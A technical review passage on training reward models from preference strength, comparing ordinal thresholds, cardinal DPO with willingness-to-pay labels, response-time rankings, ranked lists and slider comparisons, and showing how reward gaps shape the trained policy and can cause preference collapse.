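All the methods so far need someone to decide what number a grade stands for. Afsharrad and colleagues let training decide, using ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The gap between two answers is a position on a line, and thresholds divide the line into grades. With three grades in each direction and a tie in the middle there are six thresholds, from $\zeta_{-3}$ to $\zeta_3$ with no $\zeta_0$. The probability that an annotator gives A at least grade $k$ is

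$$P(\text{grade} \ge k) = \sigma(g - \zeta_k), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3$$

and the probability of exactly grade $k$ is the difference between neighbouring terms. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on A's side and their mirror images on B's. At a gap of 1, the model predicts these labels:

| Label | Probability |
|---|---|
| A much better | 12% |
| A better | 26% |
| A slightly better | 24% |
| Tie | 20% |
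| B slightly better | 11% |
| B better | 6% |
| B much better | 2% |

Every grade except the highest now has a finite target gap. "Slightly better" is most probable at a gap of 1.0, halfway between its two thresholds, so training on that label narrows any wider gap. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so training on it still widens the gap without limit. With a single grade on each side and thresholds symmetric about zero, this is the Rao-Kupper model.

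The margin loss is closer to a model of how people assign grades than Afsharrad and colleagues suggest. They criticise the older losses for having no such model, but $-\log \sigma(g - m)$ is the loss for "at least this grade" in their own model, with the threshold fixed at $m$. For the top grade, the two losses are identical. For lower grades, the margin loss leaves out the upper threshold, so it never penalises a gap that is too wide for "slightly better".

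Training fits the scores and the thresholds together, using the same comparisons. If every comparison already falls between the thresholds for its label, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same factor greater than 1 lowers the loss, so both would grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds. The overall scale of the learned thresholds therefore depends on $\lambda$, which the developer still picks by hand. The best values of $\lambda$ were between 0.1 and 5 and varied with the model and dataset.

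They tested three versions. Two maximise the probability of the observed grades, one with mirrored thresholds and one with all six thresholds free. The third, the all-threshold loss, adds a logistic penalty for each threshold that the gap is on the wrong side of. The thresholds must be mirrored if swapping the two answers only swaps the labels. The version with mirrored thresholds did best overall.

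### Results on benchmarks and held-out grades

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets with seven-level labels. The table compares the mirrored-threshold version with the best of the three older losses in each setting.

| Data and model | RewardBench, best older loss | RewardBench, thresholds | RM-Bench, best older loss | RM-Bench, thresholds |
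|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2% (margin) | 84.3% | 65.7% (margin) | 65.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 80.0% (scaled) | 77.9% | 63.0% (scaled) | 64.7% |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 80.7% (soft) | 76.8% | 62.7% (soft) | 63.7% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.5% (soft) | 80.7% | 67.3% (scaled) | 67.6% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 75.6% (scaled) | 74.9% | 62.0% (margin) | 60.1% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 73.0% (scaled) | 76.4% | 60.9% (margin) | 61.5% |

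Mirrored thresholds came first in seven of the twelve comparisons. An older loss had the highest average in four. Scaling did so twice, with Mistral on RewardBench, and the margin and soft labels did so once each. The all-threshold loss came first in the remaining comparison, with 65.8%. None of the three older losses was consistently better than the other two, so a developer would not have known in advance which of them to use. The tests didn't include the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so they can't show how much any method gains from the grades.

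A test with corrupted labels suggests that the gain in accuracy may be small. Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved a share of the HelpSteer2 labels up or down by one level and retrained the Llama model. With every label moved, it scored 84.6% on RewardBench, against 84.3% with the original labels. They attribute this to the thresholds compensating for the errors. But moving a label by one level never reverses which answer is labelled better, although it can create or break a tie. The result may therefore mean that RewardBench accuracy depends mostly on which answer is labelled better and hardly at all on the exact grade.

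The intermediate runs scored between 80.8% and 82.9%, with no steady decline. If that spread reflects ordinary variation between training runs, many of the differences in the table are too small to interpret.

Predicting the grade itself is a more direct test. Afsharrad and colleagues froze models trained with the older losses, fitted thresholds to their gaps afterwards, and compared them with their own model on 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2:

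| Training | Exact level | Within one level | Within two levels | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled, thresholds fitted later | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 2.67 |
| Margin, thresholds fitted later | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.18 |
| Soft label, thresholds fitted later | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.73 |
| Scores and thresholds trained together | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.06 |

Training the scores and thresholds together produced a clearly better model than the other three, but those three performed poorly. Wang and colleagues report that 22% of pairs in the full dataset have an average grade of zero and another 33% are one level away. If the held-out pairs are similar, a model that always predicted a tie would be exactly right on about 22% of them and within one level on about 55%, which is better than all three.

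The likely reason is that the later fit could move the thresholds but not shrink the gaps. If a model's gaps are too wide, new thresholds can't correct its overconfidence. Also fitting a factor that multiplies every gap would have made the comparison fairer. The jointly trained model beats the constant guess by about 8 points for predicting the exact level and 17 points for being within one level. It got the exact level right on 60.2% of its training pairs, twice its held-out figure, so it had partly memorised the grades.

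### Smaller errors or smaller scores?

Afsharrad and colleagues also compared their method with the plain loss on one model and dataset, Llama and HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, their method ranked 282 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 433 for the plain loss. The average lead of the wrong answer in those pairs fell from 3.83 points to 0.50, which they present as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors.

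Much of the fall in the average wrong lead could come from a change of scale. Dividing every score of the plain model by 7.6 would reduce its average wrong lead to 0.50 and its largest from about 20 to 2.6, but it would still rank every pair the same way and make the same 433 errors. The largest wrong lead under the new method was about 2.5, so the average and the maximum shrank by nearly the same factor, as they would if the new method mainly produced smaller scores.

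There are good reasons to expect smaller scores from the model with thresholds than from the plain model. The penalty on the thresholds also limits the scores, and in a related experiment without the penalty, both the thresholds and the scores kept growing. Nothing similar restrained the plain model. Afsharrad and colleagues trained for up to eight passes through the data, and Wang and colleagues found that even a second pass made Bradley-Terry models overfit. Afsharrad and colleagues also chose which saved version to keep by its accuracy, which doesn't reflect whether the gaps between scores are too large.

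Smaller scores can still be an improvement. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 3.83 for the wrong answer means 98% confidence in it, and a lead of 0.50 would mean 62%. But a developer could get the same benefit without any graded labels by dividing the scores by a constant chosen on held-out pairs. The grades would be shown to help only if the wrong answers' leads shrank relative to the same model's leads on correctly ranked pairs, and Afsharrad and colleagues do not report the leads on correctly ranked pairs.

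A change of scale can't reduce the number of errors, so the fall from 433 to 282 is better evidence that the order improved. However, it comes from only one pair of models, and the count is hard to reconcile with the benchmark results. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so 282 errors is a rate of 9%. In the main results for the same method, model and data, the error rate was 6% on Chat, 10% on Safety, 20% on Reasoning and 27% on Chat-Hard. An overall rate of 9% would require most pairs to be in Chat and Safety, but those categories hold only about 37% of the benchmark. The two analyses may have used different saved versions of the model.

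### A distribution over ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts the levels in the reward model's output. For each answer, the model produces a probability for every whole-number rating from 1 to 9, which it takes from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the nine digits as its next token. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

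$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{i=2}^{9} p_A(i) \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} p_B(j)$$

Training maximises this probability for the chosen answer and needs only ordinary binary comparisons. The developer averages an answer's ratings to give it a single score. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of the continuous version in which the ratings follow a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape.

The formula can express preferences that a single score can't. Suppose the model gives a probability of one third to each of three ratings:

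- A: 2, 4 and 9
- B: 1, 6 and 8
- C: 3, 5 and 7

A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, which is a cycle. But all three answers have an average rating of 5, so the cycle disappears when the developer reduces each answer's ratings to one number.

A fixed rating scale of 1 to 9 limits the gap between two answers to 8 points, but it doesn't make the size of the gap a measure of how much better one answer is. When A is the preferred answer, the loss is zero if the model predicts with certainty that A is a 9 and B is a 1, and it is also zero if the model predicts with certainty that A is a 6 and B is a 5.

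The paper adds a second kind of label, which marks each answer as good, normal or bad. Training steers good answers towards ratings of 7 to 9, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and bad ones towards 1 to 3. Within those ranges, the comparisons still push the chosen answer's rating up and the rejected one's down. Answers without a quality label can stay in the dataset and contribute only their comparisons.

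The quality labels helped most when people had checked them carefully. On a role-playing test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the overall results were as follows:

| Method | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 63.5% | 66.3% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 64.2% | 67.9% |
| Distribution over ratings | 64.3% | 68.1% |
| Distribution over ratings, with quality labels | 65.4% | 70.2% |

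Without the quality labels, the new method scored the same as a Bradley-Terry model that used a margin. Adding the labels raised its score by another 1 to 2 points on a test that partly measures whether the highest-scoring answer is good in absolute terms.

For general data, an AI model assigned the quality labels and people made only simple corrections. Using these labels to train a 32-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy from 66.1% to 67.3% on questions with verifiable answers but lowered it from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The researchers suspect that noise in the labels caused the drop. The labels did make the model's ratings easier to interpret. The researchers sorted the ratings into bad, normal and good, then checked the model's confidence against verified labels, and found that training with the quality labels reduced the average calibration error from 10.6% to 5.2%.

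## Can strength of preference be measured directly?

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use two examples in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to argue that vote shares are a poor measure of importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling error to the same answer with one, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong medical advice. If both votes split 99 to 1, the Bradley-Terry gap is the same, although the spelling error is trivial and the medical advice could kill someone. Collecting more votes would make the estimate of each gap more precise, but it wouldn't show which mistake is more serious.

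Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much each improvement is worth to them. Other researchers try to infer preference strength from rankings of several answers, or from signals that annotators produce without being asked, such as the time they take to decide.

### What choices alone leave open

A developer has to choose between whole models, not between single answers. Whitfill and Slocum assume that the developer's preferences between models are complete, consistent and in line with the usual axioms of expected utility. A model's value is then the sum, over prompts, of the average score of its answers. Each label records only which of two answers to a prompt the developer prefers. They prove that no training method using only these labels can find the developer's favourite model for every possible preference and every set of available models.

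Two prompts are enough for the proof. Say that one asks for the safe dose of a drug and the other asks for a cover letter. Model 1 gives the right dose but misspells a word in the letter. Model 2 spells everything correctly but gives the wrong dose. Here are two developers who value these things differently:

| | Value of the right dose | Value of correct spelling | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
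| Developer of a health assistant | 100 | 0.2 | Model 1 |
| Developer of a proofreading tool | 1 | 5 | Model 2 |

Both developers prefer the right dose to the wrong one and the clean letter to the misspelt one, so they produce identical labels. Any training method will therefore give them the same model, which will be wrong for one of them.

The theorem matters only if the developer faces a trade-off. If a third model got both prompts right, ordinal labels would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs by tracking the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the comparisons the loss ended higher than it began. Some of these may be real trade-offs, though the loss on a held-out pair can also rise because the model generalises badly.

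The proof also assumes that labels have no noise. If people's choices varied exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the developer could use repeated labels to find the gaps and recover the values in the table. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but the spelling example is an argument against it, because it suggests that how consistently people choose is different from how much the choice matters.

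### Asking what an improvement is worth

Economists have long measured preference strength by willingness to pay, the largest amount a person would give up to get one thing instead of another. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators to choose the better of two answers and then state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. If $w$ is the stated amount, the reward model minimises

$$\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - w\big)^2$$

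Money gives all prompts the same unit, so an improvement worth \$5 counts as much as five improvements worth \$1 each. The scores still have no common zero, but this doesn't change how models rank, because every model has to answer every prompt and a constant added to all the scores for one prompt raises every model's value equally. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough data, a policy trained on these scores is always the one the developer most prefers among those available. The proof assumes that the stated amounts are accurate and that the value of money doesn't depend on how much a person has already spent.

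The same idea works without a separate reward model. Cardinal DPO uses a squared loss to pull the gap between the implicit scores of two answers towards $w$. IPO uses the same loss but has one target for every pair, which is equivalent to setting $w$ to one half.

They collected more than 25,000 judgements on answers from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made the judgements for about \$15 an hour. Stating an amount reportedly added roughly 6% to 10% to the time per comparison. For some of the judgements, the annotators valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, instead of in money.

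Two randomly drawn examples show the range of values. One annotator put a value of 6.34 on a full answer to a question about data structures over an alternative that read only "#NAME?", which looks like a spreadsheet error. In another pair, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, and the more formal one was worth only 0.13 more. These amounts make sense, but votes would probably have ranked the two improvements in the same order. The argument against votes depends on pairs where nearly everyone prefers the same answer but hardly anyone cares much, and neither example is such a pair.

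### Do the stated amounts help?

Whitfill and Slocum trained one model with DPO and one with cardinal DPO, then compared each model's implicit reward gaps with stated amounts that neither had seen. Cardinal DPO's mean squared error was 56% lower. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only cardinal DPO had trained on amounts. Squared error also depends on the units. If DPO's gaps were exactly three times the stated amounts, they would contain all the information about preference strength and still have a large error. A fairer test would first multiply DPO's gaps by the constant that fits best.

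They also argue that the amounts contradict Bradley-Terry, because their distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. But the model's logistic curve describes how judgements of one pair vary. The model doesn't specify how gaps are spread across different pairs, so a pooled histogram isn't a direct test of it.

A small experiment gets closer to the question in the theorem. Two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO, which uses only binary labels, did so in 83%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that cardinal DPO alone was right in 32 of these and DPO alone in 4, while the annotator had no preference in the other 12. Measuring strength of preference therefore helped, although binary labels were usually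 enough to identify the preferred model. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which may exaggerate the difference.

In a simulation, a reward model replaced the annotators. It supplied the exact reward gap between the two responses in each pair for cardinal DPO, and only the winner for DPO. Cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large gaps. This result is an upper limit on the gain to expect from human annotators, because the gaps were free of noise and came from the same kind of model that graded the results.

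With the human amounts, the gains were much smaller:

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

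The pattern fits the theory, since cardinal DPO lost accuracy on style and gained some on substance. But both methods ranked the held-out pairs barely better than chance. With a heavier penalty for drifting from the starting model, both got only 34% right, which is worse than chance and suggests that something went wrong in the training or the test. With a lighter penalty, cardinal DPO reached 65% and DPO 50%. It is hard to know how much of these differences would remain in a model that had learned the preferences well.

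The annotators' amounts may also be unreliable. Annotators agreed with each other about 67% of the time on a small shared set, and only one of them gave an amount for each training pair. They also never had to pay what they stated, though Whitfill and Slocum point to research in which stated and real payments didn't differ greatly. If people overstated every amount by the same factor, rescaling would remove the error. The error would be more serious if they mainly overstated what they would pay for improvements that sound responsible, such as safety fixes.

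Annotators also think about money on different scales. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation so that someone who thinks in hundreds doesn't outweigh someone who thinks in cents. But this also removes real differences. If one annotator judged medical advice and another judged small talk, dividing would make the two sets of improvements look equally important.

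In the college-admissions example, stated amounts could show how much the grant information matters to low-income students. But these students have the least money to offer, so their amounts may be low even if the information matters a lot to them. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that only a single developer's preferences count.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

Xing's data on tilted bars showed that people decide faster when the difference is larger. Response times would be an easy measure of preference strength to collect, because annotation software can record them without extra questions. But some people are slower than others and some texts take longer to read, so three seconds from one annotator may mean the same as ten from another.

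Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, deal with this by using only the order of the times, and only within groups where the times are comparable, such as comparisons by the same annotator. Their example has four comparisons:

| Preferred answer | Other answer | Response time | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $b_1$ | 1.2 s | 1.7 |
| $a_2$ | $b_2$ | 1.7 s | 1.0 |
| $b_3$ | $a_3$ | 1.7 s | 0.9 |
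| $b_4$ | $a_4$ | 2.3 s | 0.5 |
| Anchor | – | – | 0 |

(The method normally puts tied times, like the two of 1.7 seconds, into separate rankings.)

Training treats each comparison as one item in a ranking, with the fastest first. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings by choosing the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. The chance of choosing an item is proportional to the exponential of its score, and here that score is the gap $g$ between two answers. The probability of the ranking is

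$$\frac{e^{1.7}}{e^{1.7} + e^{1.0} + e^{0.9} + e^{0.5} + 1} \times \frac{e^{1.0}}{e^{1.0} + e^{0.9} + e^{0.5} + 1} \times \frac{e^{0.9}}{e^{0.9} + e^{0.5} + 1} \times \frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + 1}$$

or 4.3%. If all the gaps were zero, it would be 1 in 120, or 0.8%.

The anchor is an artificial item with a gap fixed at zero, and it is always ranked last. Without it, the ranking would depend only on differences between gaps, so all four gaps could be negative, with every preferred answer scoring below its rival. If a group has only one comparison, with gap $g$, the probability is $e^{g}/(e^{g}+1)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer can therefore include comparisons without response times by putting each in its own group.

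Ranking the gaps in score between answers gives information about how much better one answer is than another, which a ranking of the answers alone lacks. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Suppes and Winet that, under reasonable assumptions, the order of all the gaps determines the scores up to a choice of unit and zero.

The loss doesn't set that unit. Multiplying all the gaps in the example by 10 raises the probability of the ranking from 4.3% to 71%, so training on a consistent ranking still widens the gaps without limit, much as training on binary labels does.

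### Testing whether gaps are the right size

To test the method, Kaufmann and colleagues introduce the Pearson distance correlation. Take random pairs of items, compute the size of the gap between their true scores and the size of the gap between their predicted scores, ignoring signs, and correlate the two:

$$\mathrm{Corr}\big(\,|r_A - r_B|,\ |\hat r_A - \hat r_B|\,\big)$$

The distance correlation is 1 if the predicted gaps are proportional to the true ones and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the true scores of three answers are 2, 1 and 0, and a model predicts 10, 1 and 0. It ranks every pair correctly, but the correlation over the three pairs is only 0.59. Doubling all the predicted scores would not change the correlation. Neither would reversing their signs, so a model that got every preference backwards could still have a perfect distance correlation. Developers therefore need to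 check accuracy too. The measure requires the true scores, so it can be calculated exactly only in simulations.

Kaufmann and colleagues simulated annotators with different speeds and trained small networks on 50 comparisons at a time. In one setting the simulated annotators never made mistakes. In the other two, they chose wrongly about 8% of the time, following either the Bradley-Terry model or a psychological model in which evidence builds up until the person decides. The table gives the distance correlation followed by accuracy, averaged over 100 runs:

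| Training | No mistakes | Bradley-Terry choices | Evidence build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry loss | 0.53, 77.7% | 0.53, 76.9% | 0.50, 76.3% |
| ResponseRank, grouped | 0.67, 82.1% | 0.68, 80.8% | 0.56, 77.7% |
| ResponseRank, one group | 0.42, 73.3% | 0.38, 71.0% | 0.33, 69.9% |
| ResponseRank, shuffled times | 0.27, 69.0% | 0.26, 67.3% | 0.23, 67.2% |

ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry results with 61% to 83% of the data. The ordinary loss also learned something about gap sizes from binary labels alone. In the lower half of the table, ResponseRank did worse than the ordinary loss when the researchers ignored differences in speed between annotators or shuffled the response times.

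Real response times were almost useless. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. On RewardBench 2, the plain loss scored 52.6%, while ResponseRank scored 47.2% with response times and 47.7% with random rankings. The recorded times included time spent answering other questions and writing justifications. They correlated with the length of the text (0.47 for the typical annotator) but hardly at all with how strongly the four people agreed (−0.08). The method might do better on data where annotators only choose between answers.

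Annotators' own statements of "slight" or "clear" preference raised the score to 53.2%, a gain that could easily be chance. Agreement among the four annotators worked best, with a score of 55.6%. With agreement, the method matched the plain loss using about 30% fewer pairs, but it needed nearly three times as many judgements because four annotators judged each pair instead of one.

The spelling objection still applies despite this success, because agreement is also a vote share: if four people all reject a response over a typo, that counts as a strong preference. The experiment does suggest that ranking by agreement is a better use of a few votes than turning them into probabilities. Using agreement as a soft label in the ordinary loss raised the score by only 0.5 points, which is within the range of chance.

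The researchers also trained policies on three simulated robots and a driving task, but did not train a language model on the scores. In these tests, they took preference strength from the true rewards. ResponseRank had the higher average final reward on three of the four tasks, but with five runs each, most differences were within the margin of error. On the swimming robot, for example, the average rose from 21 to 168, with a margin of about 200 either way.

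### Ranked lists

Annotators can also compare each answer with several others. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) does this with short clips of robot behaviour. Its method, LiRE, builds a ranked list by binary insertion. An annotator compares a new clip with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until the new clip's place is clear. Clips that the annotator finds equally good share a place. Ranking eight clips takes at most 17 comparisons and yields 28 ordered pairs, all of which go into the training data.

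If C ranks above B and B above A, C's lead over A is larger than its lead over B. Choi and colleagues call such information about relative strength second-order preference. This information is more limited than the ranking of gaps in ResponseRank, because a ranked list doesn't show whether B is closer to A or to C.

Placing each clip takes several labels, so the same budget covers fewer clips. Choi and colleagues therefore start a new list after every 100 labels. A typical list held about 47 clips on 9 levels and produced more than 1,100 pairs. Annotators have to make the comparisons one after another, which makes the work harder to share among them. The method also assumes that preferences are transitive, so it would hide any cycles.

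LiRE also changes how scores relate to choices. In place of the Bradley-Terry formula, it uses

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{r_A}{r_A + r_B}$$

where all scores are positive. This is the older form of the Bradley-Terry model, with the strength itself as the score instead of its logarithm. Choi and colleagues call it a linear score function, but it has nothing to do with a linear reward, and the log-odds are no longer the gap between the scores. They are the gap between the logarithms of the scores.

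The two versions can predict exactly the same choices while spacing the scores differently. If A, B and C have ordinary scores of 2, 1 and 0, their scores under the new formula are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. A's lead over B, which equalled B's lead over C under the ordinary scores, is now 2.7 times as large. Under the ordinary scores, a policy that produces A and C equally often ties with one that always produces B. Under the new formula, the mixed policy averages 4.19 against 2.72, so training would favour it. Because both versions predict the same choices, votes on these answers could not show which spacing is right.

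For the robots, stretching the high scores helped. These are success rates after training on 500 simulated labels, averaged over six runs:

| Labels | Score in the formula | Close a box | Turn a dial | Pull a lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | Exponential | 10.3% | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| Ranked lists | Exponential | 22.7% | 65.9% | 57.9% |
| Separate pairs | Proportional | 11.3% | 77.3% | 70.2% |
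| Ranked lists | Proportional | 51.5% | 79.1% | 95.7% |

Lists and the new formula each improved the results, and closing a box needed both. Success rates varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 18 percentage points. On a sweeping task, LiRE did slightly worse than training on separate pairs with the ordinary formula. On a task in which the robot presses a button behind a wall, LiRE succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56% for a policy trained on the true reward. A high success rate therefore doesn't prove that the learned scores match the true ones.

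In a test with human labels, one of the researchers labelled 200 comparisons for each method. The success rate at pressing a button was 38% with separate pairs and the ordinary formula, 78% with lists and the ordinary formula, and 91% with lists and the new formula. These conditions were favourable because a single expert judged a clear-cut task.

The new formula would be awkward for language models. Adding a constant to all the ordinary scores for one prompt is harmless. Under the new formula, the scores could instead be multiplied by a constant without changing any predicted choice, but doubling them would double that prompt's weight in the policy's average reward. A training method that rescales the scores within each prompt would avoid this, but it would also undo any attempt to mark some prompts as more important.

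Recent evidence on whether rankings beat pairs is mixed. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had a vision-language model rank three, four or five images of a robot at a time. They trained reward models on the rankings either with Plackett-Luce or by splitting them into pairs for the Bradley-Terry loss. In each of three tasks, at least one size of ranking did about as well as the pairwise methods or better, and the best set-up reached an average success rate of 86%. This comparison favours rankings, though, because they were tried at three sizes and the pairwise methods at only one. Splitting a ranking into pairs often worked as well as modelling it whole, so much of the benefit may come from getting more comparisons from each request.

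### Comparisons on a slider

A slider lets people choose an answer and show how much better it is in one movement. Tournesol, a public platform where volunteers judge which videos deserve wide recommendation, has used one since its early days. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) describe a scale from 0 (the left video is far better) to 100 (the right video is far better). They chose comparisons over ratings of single videos because people overuse the ends of rating scales and mean different things by the same rating. For instance, if only very strict reviewers watched mathematics videos, those videos would get unfairly low reliability ratings. Contributors can also state how confident they are, from 0 to 3.

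Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, supply the mathematics. Let $v$ be the slider position, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with positive values favouring A. The probability of a position depends on the gap $g$ between A and B:

$$p(v \mid g) \propto f(v)\, e^{v g}$$

The developer chooses $f$, which describes where people put the slider when two items are equally good. If the only positions are −1 and 1, and both are equally likely for equal items, this becomes the Bradley-Terry model, with scores half the usual size. Tournesol assumes that every position is equally likely for equal items. The average position is then

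$$\mathbb{E}[v] = \coth g - \frac{1}{g}$$

where $\coth$ is the hyperbolic cotangent. Apart from any penalty on large scores, training on one label pulls the gap towards the value at which the average position equals the recorded one. A slider therefore gives a finite target even if each pair has only one label. Binary labels can't do this because they are always at one end of the scale.

The target depends on the choice of $f$. The table compares Tournesol's assumption with a Gaussian $f$ of variance 1:

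| Slider position | $v$ | Gap, all positions equally likely | Gap, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| 95 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

Moving the slider from 75 to 95 multiplies the gap by 5.6 under one assumption and by 1.8 under the other, so choosing $f$ is much like choosing a link function for votes. The developer gets a direct report of preference strength but still has to decide how to convert it into a distance.

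With the Gaussian choice, the loss is the squared difference between the gap and the label, which Whitfill and Slocum also use for willingness to pay. Fageot and colleagues prove that a single extreme label can then move the scores by any amount, so an annotator who enters 1,000 for a minor difference, such as a misplaced comma, could distort the whole model. When the labels have fixed limits, as on a slider, and the loss includes a penalty on large scores, there is a limit to how far one label can move the scores. Fageot and colleagues also prove that moving the slider towards A always raises A's score.

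In simulations with 500 items, the researchers found that the error in the scores fell as the number of slider positions increased, and approached the error for a continuous slider. Tournesol chose 21 positions as a compromise between precision and ease of use. The simulated labels followed the same model that the researchers fitted, so the result doesn't show how precisely people can place a slider.

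These guarantees cover models that give each item its own free score, which can't score an item that nobody has compared. A reward model has to score new answers, and answers share features. Suppose the only feature has value 2 for A and 1 for B. A label that favours A raises the feature's weight, which widens the gap but also raises B's score, possibly above that of a third answer. In *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) developed a version that can score new items because its scores are linear in the features. They identified conditions on the features under which a label for A over B always raises A's score and lowers B's. In their experiments, the new models were more accurate, especially with little data, but most feature sets didn't guarantee this behaviour.

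## When do fine differences in reward change the trained model?

Some uses of a reward model depend only on the order of its scores. Standard policy training also needs accurate gaps between the scores, because the size of each gap affects how often the trained policy generates each answer.

### Picking the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling, in which the developer keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the policy writes A, B and C equally often, and A scores highest and C lowest. The best of four answers is then A 80% of the time, B 19% and C 1%, regardless of the gaps between their scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n sampling.

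The size of the score gaps matters again when the developer adds up scores from two reward models. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example with two qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One answer beats a reference answer 90% of the time on both. Another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% of the time on harmlessness. The two answers tie, each leading the reference by a total of 4.39 points. Halving all the harmlessness scores would put the first answer ahead, 3.30 to 2.10, without changing how either reward model ranks any pair.

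### How training turns gaps into probabilities

Standard policy training maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times a penalty for drifting from the starting model. One policy does this best:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see where the formula comes from, imagine moving a little probability from answer B to answer A. The average score changes in proportion to the gap $r_A - r_B$, and the penalty changes too. At the best policy the two effects cancel for every pair of answers, which gives

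$$\log \frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}$$

If the starting model writes A and B equally often and A scores 1 point higher, the trained policy splits 73 to 27 between them at $\beta = 1$ and 88 to 12 at $\beta = 0.5$. The table shows how often it writes A for three different gaps, along with the vote that each gap represents under Bradley-Terry:

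| $\beta$ | Gap of 0.04 (51% prefer A) | Gap of 1 (73% prefer A) | Gap of 2.20 (90% prefer A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 73% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 88% | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A transformation of the rewards can change the trained policy even if it keeps the ranking of answers the same. With $\beta = 1$ and equal starting probabilities, scores of 2, 1 and 0 lead to a policy that writes the three answers 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With scores of 10, 1 and 0, the policy writes the top answer 99.98% of the time.

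Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the trained policy, because the constant cancels out in $Z(x)$. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, which developers tune anyway, so the overall scale of the scores matters little. But developers normally use a single $\beta$ for every prompt, so the policy changes far more on a prompt where the responses' scores differ by 5 than on one where they differ by 0.5.

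### Preference collapse

At $\beta = 1$, a policy that starts out giving two answers equal probability reproduces the vote shares exactly. With a lighter penalty, it exaggerates the majority's share, and with no penalty it always writes the answer with the highest score, even if only 51% of people prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences all but disappear. This can happen even when the reward model is accurate, since a reward gap of 0.04 correctly represents a 51 to 49 vote.

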